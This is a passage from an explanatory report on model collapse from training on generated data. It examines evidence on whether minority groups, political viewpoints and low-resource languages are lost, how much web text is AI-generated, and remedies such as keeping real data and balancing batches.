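The narrow model avoids this harm only because it has barely learned the rare feature. The main term in the bias multiplies each feature's true effect by (θ / (s + θ))². For the rare feature, that factor is 83% in the narrow model and 0.8% in the wide one. The wide model learns both the rare feature's true effect and the generator's errors about it.

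Counting only these two terms, people with the rare feature are better off with the wide model unless p₂² times the squared mismatch exceeds the squared true effect. With 10% synthetic data, the squared mismatch would have to be over 100 times the squared true effect. With only synthetic data, it would just have to exceed the squared true effect. A minority is therefore much more likely to be worse off with a larger model when generated data has replaced nearly all the real data about that minority.

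The calculation also changes when the generator underrepresents a group. Suppose a dataset has 90,000 real examples, 5% of them from the minority, and 10,000 synthetic examples, 1% of them from the minority. The group has 4,500 real examples and 100 synthetic ones, so about 2% of its data is synthetic, compared with 10% of the whole dataset. For the same mismatch, its floor would be about a twentieth of what it would be if 10% of its data were synthetic. But the group's share of the whole dataset would fall from 5% to 4.6%, and further if later generators underrepresented it too.

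## What happened to minority groups in experiments with generated data?

In experiments that measured groups, training on generated data often widened the gaps between them, but sometimes narrowed them. The smallest groups did not reliably lose the most. In the best-known result, men disappeared from the celebrity pictures generated by a chain of models, even though they made up 42% of the original photographs.

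### Which faces disappeared

Wyllie and colleagues used four image datasets. CelebA and FairFace contain faces, and FairFace's photographs, about 108,500 in total, are roughly balanced by race and gender. The other two datasets contain digits, which the researchers coloured red or green to imitate two social groups. In the main experiment, each image generator trained only on pictures from the previous generator. A new classifier then trained on each generator's pictures, using labels from the previous classifier, so labelling mistakes could build up too.

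On CelebA, the classifiers predicted whether a face was labeled "attractive", a label that is subjective and often wrong in this dataset. The paper reports a 15% drop in accuracy and the complete erasure of the "minoritized" group. Both results come from the double chain of generators and classifiers, which used no real photographs after the first generation. The generators alone caused the loss of men, because in this version nothing from the classifiers fed back into them.

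Much of the drop in accuracy came at the very start of the chain. A classifier trained on real photographs got about 82% right, while the classifiers trained on generated pictures started at around 60% and ended near 50%, the level of random guessing. The 15% drop is therefore presumably relative, not 15 percentage points.

Wyllie and colleagues use "minoritized" for the group that a model's behaviour disadvantages, even if that group is the larger one. For CelebA, they chose which group to call minoritized after seeing that the generators drifted towards women. If women had vanished instead, the paper could still have reported that the minoritized group was erased.

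Chance can't explain the loss of such a large group. If every generation had 10,000 pictures and each model copied the proportions exactly, chance would typically move a 42% share by only about 1.6 percentage points over ten generations. The generators must have drifted systematically. Some of the loss may also be measurement error, because another classifier labelled the generated faces as male or not. It was 98% accurate on real photographs, but the CelebA pictures became useless for training within five generations, and it may well misjudge faces that badly degraded.

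On FairFace, the racial imbalance seems to have arisen with the first generator, which trained on real, balanced photographs but produced too few faces of people who weren't white. Later pictures got much worse, but Wyllie and colleagues report that the proportions of the groups stayed steady. This suggests that the generator was too limited to represent everyone, rather than that the loss built up over generations. The evidence is shaky, though, because the classifier that assigned race chose the right one of seven categories for only 62% of real faces and was far more accurate for white faces than for any others.

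The experiments with coloured digits show most clearly that a model can collapse without erasing a group. In one dataset, almost every picture resembled an 8 after 40 generations, but red and green digits were still about equally common. In the other, made from photographs of house numbers, the digits drifted towards 3, and green digits below 5 grew from 42% of the data to about 60%. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which category will take over.

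Varying the larger colour group's starting share from 50% to 90% had little effect on what the generators produced. Under Claim 3, we would expect the smaller group to suffer more as its starting share fell. The test covered only coloured digits, and colour is an easy feature to learn, so it provides little evidence about groups that differ from the majority in complicated ways.

### When equal treatment means a useless model

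Wyllie and colleagues also ran chains in which a classifier trained on the original data labelled every generation's pictures. Comparing the two kinds of chain reveals a problem with measuring fairness in a collapsing model. Their main measure was the equalised odds difference:

difference = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|)

TPR is the share of people deserving a favourable label who get it, FPR is the share of people not deserving one who get it anyway, and the subscripts indicate the two groups. The difference is 0 when both rates are the same for the two groups and 1 at worst.

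On the coloured digits, the classifiers with the fixed source of labels ended up 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the chained ones. They eventually stopped telling the digits apart and gave every picture the favourable label, which reduced their equalised odds difference to 0 on the first set of digits. The chained classifiers adapted to the changing pictures and kept more of their accuracy, but they came to give the favourable label only to the majority group, and their equalised odds difference on the first set was about 0.6 higher.

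A developer who compared each classifier only with the one before it would have noticed none of this. In that comparison, the chained classifiers had almost perfect accuracy and fairness because each had learned to copy its predecessor.

Including real data in training slowed the damage considerably. In Wyllie and colleagues' experiments on the first set of digits, accuracy and fairness generally got worse as the generated share of the training data rose. Rebalancing the groups during training also helped. The researchers call training on only generated data a worst case, because all of that data came from the immediately preceding model. Web data would contain output from many different models.

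### Experiments in which gaps narrowed

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, kept the original pictures in the dataset throughout. In each generation, they trained a new image generator on the current dataset, added some of its pictures and trained several classifiers on the result. They limited how many old generated pictures stayed in the dataset and filtered out poor ones. The groups were digits of different colours in one dataset and related kinds of object that shared one label in another, CIFAR-20/100, so again they were not social groups.

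The experiments measured fairness as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between all pairs of groups. They also recorded the largest difference between any two groups and the accuracy on the worst-served groups.

On the digits, most classifiers became slightly more accurate over ten generations and the average gap between colours narrowed slightly, even when some colours were much more common than others in the original dataset. Results for the worst-served groups were less consistent. When colours were evenly mixed, these results improved in VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but declined in three other networks. When colours were uneven, they declined substantially in VGG-19 and improved in AlexNet.

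On CIFAR-20/100, the gaps narrowed in every classifier trained from scratch, but accuracy often fell, by up to 20% in the smallest network. A gap can narrow even when every group is worse off. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 65% on one group and from 70% to 60% on another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. The generated pictures were also very poor. The generators never scored below 210 on a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better. Good generators score below 10 on similar pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such low quality may reduce bias by adding noise.

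In the experiments that started with classifiers already trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell faster and more of the networks became less fair. Developers usually start from a pre-trained model, so these experiments are arguably more realistic.

The last dataset Zhang and colleagues used, Hard ImageNet, directly tests reliance on spurious features. Each of its 15 classes has a typical background, such as snow behind skis. To see whether a classifier relied on the background, they covered up the object. If a classifier still labels a picture "skis" when the skis are covered, it is probably using the snow. After several generations of training on a mix of real and generated pictures, all the classifiers relied less on the background, although their overall accuracy tended to fall. Relying less on the background should help with unusual pictures, such as skis in a shop, but Zhang and colleagues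 didn't test those separately.

To explain why the results differed, they propose a formula, which in simplified form is

next bias = (1 − γ) · (1 + δ) · current bias

Here γ is a model's capacity to resist bias, and δ combines the bias in the original data, the poor quality of the generated pictures and the generator's preference for common kinds of picture. If δ is 0.3, a model's bias falls by 9% per generation when γ is 0.3 but rises by 17% when γ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues assume that γ is higher in larger models, so they expect less bias to build up in them, which is the opposite of Claim 4.

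They call the formula a conjecture, and their results don't clearly support its assumption about size. VGG-19, the largest of their networks, did badly on the unevenly coloured digits. They also class AlexNet as a smaller model and ResNet-50 as a larger one, although AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters.

### A gender gap in biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gives more direct evidence about people than experiments with digits and objects, because its training texts describe men and women in 28 professions. Irina Proskurina, Antoine Gourru and Julien Velcin trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 27,752 human-written biographies, with the same number for each profession, and then on biographies that the model itself had written.

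They generated these biographies in two ways. In the seeded method, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so nearly half of the average text was human-written. In the few-shot method, the model received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from scratch.

To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and combined the differences:

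gap = √(average of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²)

A difference of 13 points in every profession would give a gap of 13. Squaring the differences gives large ones more weight and prevents a bias against men in one profession from cancelling a bias against women in another.

The experiment measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. It also included a control model trained repeatedly on the human biographies. The table matches the three versions by total training rounds. The first round always used human text, and each later round continued training the model from the previous one.

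| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human only: gap | Human only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 2 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 3 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 4 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 5 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
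| 6 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

By the fifth round, the seeded model and the human-only control had almost the same MMLU score, but the gender gap was 20.37 for the seeded model and 12.57 for the control. Repeated training on a small set of biographies seems to have damaged general knowledge whether people or a model wrote them, while the wider gender gap appeared only with generated text.

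The researchers also ran a version in which every round started from the original model, so only the text passed from one round to the next. The gap then reached 18.34 with seeded text and 19.66 with few-shot text, while MMLU stayed above 37. Across both versions and both kinds of text, all 20 measurements after training on generated text were above 13.18, while all four later measurements in the control were below it. The paper gives no margins of error, but a pattern that consistent is unlikely to be noise.

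The few-shot gap in the main version rose and then returned almost to where it began. This was probably not a recovery, because the model's MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing and its accuracy on professions from 80% to 72%. If a model calls everyone in a pair of professions an attorney, it is equally accurate for male and female attorneys, much like the classifiers that gave every digit the same label. The gap for attorneys fell from 43.8 points in the third round to 0.2 in the sixth.

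### Does bias come first?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before the usual signs of collapse appear, so a drop in fairness could serve as an early warning. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded version while the gap grew. But they measured perplexity on the text the models were trained on in that round, and a model gets better at predicting text as it trains on it. The control's perplexity also improved, from 16.07 to 12.01. These measurements don't cover how well the models would have predicted new human writing, so they can't establish that the models hadn't begun to collapse.

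The first round of generated text is better evidence. In the seeded version, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. When training restarted from the original model, the gap rose by 4.3 points while the MMLU score and accuracy on professions stayed level. In later rounds, it is less clear which changes first. Between the second and fourth rounds of the main seeded version, the gap stayed level while the MMLU score fell by more than six points.

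Other measures of bias are less consistent too. The gap between the probabilities the model assigned to men's and women's biographies grew almost as much in the control as with generated text. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a similar one, the seeded model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability 57.8% of the time at the start, 61.3% after one round of generated text and 55.6% at the end. A third measure of stereotyping doubled, but the researchers don't report it for the control, so repeated training could be the cause.

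Between the first and last seeded rounds, two professions, attorney and nurse, accounted for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gap. The model's accuracy for female attorneys went from 20.5 to 49.0 points below its accuracy for male attorneys. Its accuracy for male nurses went from 8.8 to 42.8 points below its accuracy for female nurses. In this test, those errors meant classifying female attorneys as paralegals and male nurses as physicians.

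Rarity doesn't predict these stereotyped associations well. Men are about 9% of the nurses in the test data, and women are about 10% of the rappers. Male nurses fell much further behind, but the gap for female rappers shrank from 15.3 points to 5.3. Gaps for individual professions also varied a lot between rounds. The gap for physicians rose from 5.1 points in one round to 43.7 in the next.

The differences in accuracy support the claim that generated data can strengthen gender stereotypes. But the experiment didn't measure whether women or men became rarer in the generated biographies, so it doesn't test whether a small group disappears.

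### One political viewpoint crowding out another

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, directly measured shares, though of political viewpoints rather than social groups. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write a new set of articles by continuing passages from the originals, and trained the next model on those. A separate classifier labeled the slant of each article.

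Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 produced 46.8% right-leaning articles and about 5% left-leaning ones. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. After six rounds of training on generated text, it reached 67.6% and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35% throughout, so left-leaning articles must have almost vanished, even though they made up a third of the original data.

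In one example, the models consistently changed "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants" in an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy. The first fine-tuned model already made this change, and it had not been trained on any generated articles, so training on generated text didn't introduce it.

How GPT-2 generated the articles may explain part of the drift. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which involves no random sampling of words. Like the beam search in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, this favours likely text.

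Keeping real articles in the data largely prevented the drift. When 10% of the articles in each round were real, 41.9% of the output was right-leaning after ten rounds. When each round's articles were added to all the earlier ones, the figure was 42.7%. Both methods also kept the text readable.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that bias and collapse have different causes, so preventing one may not prevent the other. They give three reasons, all of which have weaknesses.

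The first experiment is a simulation with samples so large that chance plays almost no part. The distribution still became narrower and shifted towards its initial bias. However, each model in the simulation gave extra weight to outputs that were already likely under the previous model. This rule narrows the distribution by design, as a low temperature does. The simulation shows that bias can be amplified without sampling error, but it doesn't show that language models learn in this way.

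The second is an experiment that began with only centrist articles. Even with 10% real articles in each round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, while text quality held up. Wang and colleagues treat the rise as amplified bias, but it could simply mean that the model was learning its data better, because a model that had perfectly learned the original articles would produce only centrist ones.

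The third comes from inside the model. They compared 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and checked how changes in each of its 9,216 neurons, the small units that make up the network, went along with changes in slant and in text quality. The changes in 3,243 neurons were significantly related to slant and those in 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both sets. If the two sets had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

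3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216 ≈ 364

The actual overlap is barely higher, which fits the idea that slant and quality change separately. However, a test at this significance level would flag about 460 neurons by chance, so the quality set could contain many false positives. These are also correlations, and a single cause could affect slant through some neurons and quality through others.

Perplexity was again a poor measure of text quality. It improved with each generation even as the articles turned into repetitive fragments, because repetition is easy to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on a separate program that rates whether sentences make sense.

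### A test on low-resource languages

Jarvis and colleagues include a short test of small languages, which the experiments described so far did not cover. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several Latin-alphabet languages. English and French had low perplexity, while Indonesian and Albanian had high perplexity and were in the tail of the combined distribution. After they added text generated in each language, all the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap, with Swedish and Polish moving the most.

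Jarvis and colleagues read this as support for the idea that collapse erases low-resource languages first. But they don't describe training any model on the generated text. The same GPT-2 apparently scored the sentences before and after, so the result reflects a change in the collection of sentences, not a model losing a language.

The averages for languages in the tail would shift most in such a test even if nothing were lost. Suppose the average log-perplexity is 6 for real Polish sentences and 4 for real English ones, and generated sentences score 3 in both languages. If a third of the sentences are generated, the Polish average falls by 1 and the English average by only 0.33. The Polish average falls three times as far because real Polish has a higher log-perplexity under GPT-2.

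GPT-2's perplexity is also a poor measure of how rare a language is on the web, because OpenAI trained the model mainly on English. A language can have high perplexity because little of GPT-2's training data was in that language. Swedish and Polish, the two languages that moved most, both have far more text online than Albanian.

The reported sentence counts are also inconsistent. The chart's caption gives 15,000 real sentences and 5,000 generated ones, but the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and ask for more work. A proper test of Claim 3 would use chains of multilingual models and measure their errors on new human writing in every language.

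### How large the models were

The table sets the results beside the models and data that produced them.

| Experiment | Models | Data after the first round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyllie and colleagues, CelebA | Small image generators and classifiers | Generated only | Men fell from 42% of pictures to 0% |
| Wyllie and colleagues, FairFace | Small image generators and classifiers | Generated only | Pictures got much worse, but group balance held |
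| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-20/100 from scratch | Classifiers of up to about 140 million parameters | Real and generated | Gaps narrowed, often with lower accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-20/100 pre-trained | The same classifiers | Real and generated | Accuracy fell faster, and fairness fell in more models |
| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, seeded | 0.5 billion parameters | Real openings with generated endings | Gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 |
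| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, few-shot | 0.5 billion parameters | Generated only | Gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8, then fell to 13.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Generated only | Right-leaning share rose from 53.7% to 67.6% |
| Jarvis and colleagues | GPT-2 | No retraining described | Perplexity moved most for Swedish and Polish |

None of these experiments shows what happens in a frontier model. The largest language model tested has 0.5 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion. Each experiment also kept the generator's size fixed, so none of them can test Claim 4.

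Wang and colleagues expect that showing the same effect in a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take much more generated text than the few million words of articles used with GPT-2, because such a model has already learned from far more text. But frontier developers also train on vastly more web text, and the amount of generated material in it could be larger by a similar factor.

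## Do real training conditions produce this loss?

Real training conditions probably don't produce the dramatic collapse seen in chains of models that learn only from each other's output. Developers keep their old data, which keeps average error limited in theory and in most experiments. Few of the studies separately measured whether rare cases survive. Conditions are worse for some small languages, which have little human-written text online and a lot of machine translation.

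### What changes when old data stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that the accumulate regime is closer to reality than replacement, because older text stays on the internet when generated text is added. They compare the two regimes in a simple regression, where the error has an exact formula.

The first model learns a rule from T real examples with d features each, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Its average squared error on new data is

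E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

This model then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. Under replacement, every generation adds another E₁, so the error after n generations is n × E₁. Under accumulation, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the data. Their noise moves the learned rule only 1/i as far, and because the error is squared, it grows by only E₁/i². The total is

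error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the chain runs. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁:

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the third column, each model trains on as much data as it would under accumulation, but the previous model generates all of it. The error still grows without limit, though slowly. So the larger dataset accounts for much of the benefit of accumulation, and keeping the old examples for the rest. Under accumulation, only 1% of the data is real by generation 100, yet the error is just 63% above its starting value.

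The error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found for mixed data doesn't appear here because the generator has a different fault in each theory. In the regression chain, its only fault is random error from a limited sample, so a larger T lowers E₁ and the ceiling with it. The floor comes from a wrong rule in the generator, which more examples can't correct. Real models presumably have both faults.

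The experiments mostly match the regression. Besides language models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained generators of molecular shapes, whose error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when data accumulated. The exception was a face generator trained on CelebA, whose error kept rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. It still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. This is only an impression from sample pictures, but an average error could easily fail to show such a loss.

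### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the danger has been exaggerated. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper. They reviewed 28 earlier papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error on real data: whether it rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. Four concern the shape of the model's output: shrinking variance, lost or blended clusters, vanishing tails, and invented examples that real data would never contain. The last defines collapse as extra data becoming less useful.

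Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain of bell curves moves further and further from the original. The growing distance comes from random drift in the average, not from the loss of the tails, though the tails also vanish.

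Schaeffer and colleagues judge which results matter by how they think developers train large models. In their account, computation, the amount of data and its quality all increase. Meta, for instance, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. They also describe generated data accumulating alongside real data, whose share falls. They therefore give little weight to the most alarming experiments, which replace all the data in every generation. They conclude that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

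One estimate of the time to total collapse, when only one outcome remains, assumes that every model copies the proportions in a random sample. The number of generations this takes grows with the size of the dataset. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could by this estimate train trillions of models before noticing anything.

That figure is not very reassuring about minorities, because items with few examples disappear long before total collapse, which is the last stage. The estimate also leaves out the preference for typical output, which speeds up the loss.

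The evidence for reassurance is good for average error but thin for tails. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose real tail data, though they say nobody knows how much or how quickly, and they add that subgroups often bear a disproportionate share of the harm. They also knew of no work connecting definitions of collapse other than average error to how data accumulates. Qiao and colleagues have since made one such connection by studying variance and biased filters under accumulation.

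### The reply about small languages

Jarvis and colleagues accept much of this and build on the concession about subgroups. They reply that the trillions of models depend on plentiful data, which many languages don't have. The theory supports this, because how long a rare item survives depends on how many examples of it there are.

The collapse argument applies better to the words and expressions within a language than to the language itself. People choose a multilingual model's language by writing in it, so the model will keep producing Albanian as long as people write to it in Albanian. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that this could lessen the collapse. But a prompt in Albanian doesn't ensure that the model keeps using the language's rarer words and regional expressions.

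Jarvis and colleagues introduce the next step, a conjecture, with "it seems plausible". The amount of human writing online depends on a community's wealth and internet access, but generated text is cheap, so how much of it people publish may come to depend more on population. Suppose two countries with different languages each have 50 million people. One has a billion human-written pages online and the other has 10 million. If people in each country publish 100 million generated pages, generated pages make up 9% of the first country's total and 91% of the second's.

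Jarvis and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which generated text makes up roughly the same share of every language's data. Large languages might then suffer first, because a plateau caused by synthetic data matters more once data is plentiful. Small communities may also feel pressured to publish generated text to keep their language visible in combined datasets, and so damage their own data.

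Even if the conjecture about shares is right, not every theory predicts that a high synthetic share is harmful. If each generation in the regression above adds ten times as much generated data as there was real data, extending the calculation gives a ceiling of about 1.14 times E₁. This is lower than the 1.64 for equal amounts because larger batches contain less random error. The conjecture implies severe collapse only if the generator also makes systematic mistakes in the small language. That is likely enough, since models usually perform worse in such languages, but this separate assumption needs its own evidence.

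### How much web text is generated?

Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they measure different things. Most use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages where developers get much of their training text.

The most thorough study of AI-generated web content is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages for the Pew Research Center. Visokay and colleagues also cite Dolezal and colleagues, who studied pages newly saved by the Internet Archive. *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds* describes the company Graphite's analysis of 65,000 web addresses. Graphite called an article AI-generated if a detector judged no more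 than half of it to be human.

| Estimate | What it covers | Generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, up to May 2025 | about half |

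Generated text makes up a far larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, which still includes decades of older writing. The figure for dated pages is less certain than it looks, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center notes that these are not a random subset.

No detector is perfect. If p is the true share of generated pages, s the proportion of them that a detector catches and f the proportion of human pages it flags by mistake, then

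share flagged = p·s + (1 − p)·f

which gives p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f). With s at 72% and f at 4.5%, roughly the values that Visokay and colleagues found for their main detector on English, flags on 30% of pages would mean a true share of about 38%. They used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and error rates that vary by kind of page. To estimate f, they treated every flag on a page from before 2022 as a mistake.

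Bestvater and colleagues used the same main detector without such a correction. The missing correction alone can't explain the gap between their 10% for English pages and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for pages only in English. In the Pew study, the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so Bestvater and colleagues probably set a stricter threshold, which would miss more text that AI had only edited.

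The figures by language come closest to testing the conjecture by Jarvis and colleagues, and they suggest the opposite. In August 2026, the generated share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without any English. This gap of 15.8 percentage points was up from 0.6 in early 2023.

However, this is weak evidence against the conjecture. The non-English group combines German and Japanese with far smaller languages, which could have much higher shares of generated text without changing the average much. The detector also caught only 36% of generated text in the non-English tests, and 55.5% of the sample's non-English pages are in languages those tests didn't include. Because the detector very rarely flags human-written text outside English, the correction there amounts to dividing the flagged share by 0.36. If the detector catches only 18% of generated text in some language, the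 true share in that language is about double the estimate.

Generated text is also most common on sites that few others link to. It made up 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected. A developer could therefore avoid much of it by favouring well-connected sites. But the least connected tier also includes small businesses, local organisations and personal websites, so favouring the others would repeat the exclusion that Bender and colleagues described.

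### Machine translation and small Wikipedias

For small languages, the better evidence comes from studies of machine translation, which filled parts of the web with generated text years before ChatGPT. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) gathered 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and grouped those that were translations of one another. On average, a translated sentence belonged to a group spanning 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 in the ten with the least.

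Sentences that appeared in many languages were worse translations. Groups of matching sentences in eight or more languages averaged 68.3 on an automatic quality score, against 74.5 for groups in two languages. Thompson and colleagues infer that machines produced most of the large groups, and that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The inference is reasonable, but they tested quality only in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they couldn't calculate what fraction of all sentences had a translation for the 36 languages with the least text.

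The translated text is also unrepresentative. In a sample of English sentences, the share that linguists classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% among sentences that appeared in two languages to 40.1% among those in eight or more. Many came from low-quality advice articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which somebody had probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A language's text can therefore grow, even as a share of the web, while becoming less about the people who speak the language.

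These pages date from 2017 to 2020, which weakens a common reassurance, noted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that leading laboratories already hold text from before generated content spread. That text is overwhelmingly human in English, but a small language has less of it, and it may already contain a lot of poor machine translation. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues would largely miss this older machine translation, because they count flags from before 2022 as errors.

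Wikipedia influences models more than its size suggests, because developers often repeat its articles several times in their training data. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), when Kenneth Wehr took over managing the Greenlandic edition, he deleted almost everything in it because he thought it couldn't survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

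Those are volunteers' estimates, but an audit found a similar level in Swahili. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares Wikipedia's language editions, checked which articles came from bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), 15% of Hindi ones and 7% or fewer in most European editions. Flagged articles aren't necessarily badly written, because people can correct the tool's translations. The audit identified bots mainly by usernames ending in "bot". Leaving out the flagged articles barely changed the study's results on how differently the editions present religion.

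*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Swedish edition, like the one in the Philippine language Cebuano, has millions of pages made by automatic methods, so automation doesn't always follow scarcity. The editions may differ more in how many people are available to check those pages. Wikipedia editors recently restricted contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding swapped sources and unsupported sentences, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. An edition with a handful of volunteers can't do this on the same scale.

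So the share of generated text already seems to be high in some small languages. This fits the conjecture by Jarvis and colleagues better than the comparison of English with all other languages does. But none of these studies trained a model on the text, so they don't show that a model loses anything when trained on it.

### What large training runs have found

Some generated text ends up in training data by accident, but developers also produce it deliberately, choosing what kind to make and how much to use. The largest systematic study of this practice is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

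The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce two main kinds of synthetic text. For the first, the model rewrote real web pages, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages. The researchers then trained models on natural web text, synthetic text, or mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic.

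With large amounts of training data, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on natural text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained on natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on two thirds textbooks did worse.

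Model size had a modest effect, which bears on Claim 4. With rewritten text, a mixture that was two-thirds synthetic did slightly better than one that was one-third synthetic as the training data grew, but slightly worse as the models grew. The benefit of making textbooks a third of the mixture also seemed to shrink in larger models. The researchers conclude that larger models tolerate a high synthetic share less well. However, the differences are small, and the forecasts for models of up to 400 billion parameters go far beyond the sizes they trained.

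These results suggest that carefully chosen synthetic data is unlikely to cause a sudden collapse, at least after one round of training, which is all the study covers. They provide much less evidence about minority groups, because the study measured average loss on English text from 15 sources and did not score any dialect, language community or social group separately.

One of their findings does concern rare items, namely words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training data. Some of these words raised the loss, and no training set covered them all. Natural web text covered the widest range of words but did not give the best average loss, so a developer who chose data by average loss alone would have chosen a mixture over the set with the widest vocabulary.

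Rewriting could affect dialects in a similar way. When a model rewrites a Nigerian blog post in the style of Wikipedia, it may keep the facts but remove the Nigerian English. Training on the new version might well lower the average loss, because standard prose is easier to predict and closer to much of the test material. The study did not test this. To measure how much of the dialect is lost, researchers could train models on original and rewritten versions of the same posts and compare their loss on new Nigerian writing.

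## What can preserve minority groups in a model?

The most dependable way to preserve minority groups in a model is to keep plenty of real data about them. Other methods include choosing training examples more evenly, reserving part of the model for rare classes, and concentrating training on the worst-served group. Most helped the minority in small tests, but several made results worse for the majority, and many work only if each example's group is known.

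### Balancing each batch

Wyllie and colleagues tried a remedy called STAR on the same kinds of chain in which men disappeared from celebrity pictures. Models train on small batches of examples, and STAR builds each batch in four steps:

1. Draw more examples than the batch needs. The surplus was usually 25%, so a batch of 100 would come from a pool of 125.
2. Use classifiers to guess each example's group and its label, such as "attractive".
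3. Give every combination of group and label an equal quota. With two groups and two labels, that is 25 places each.
4. Fill the quotas as far as the pool allows, then fill any remaining places at random.

The surplus limits how much STAR can raise a combination's share. If a combination makes up 5% of the previous model's output, a pool of 125 contains about six examples of it, so its share of the batch rises only to about 6%. If each generator copied those proportions exactly, the share would take about eight generations to reach 25%. A generator that loses the combination quickly would cancel the gain.

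STAR worked best in chains of classifiers, where the pictures stayed the same and each classifier learned from its predecessor's labels. On both sets of coloured digits and on CelebA, STAR significantly reduced the differences in how the classifiers treated the two groups. Accuracy improved on the handwritten digits but fell on the house numbers.

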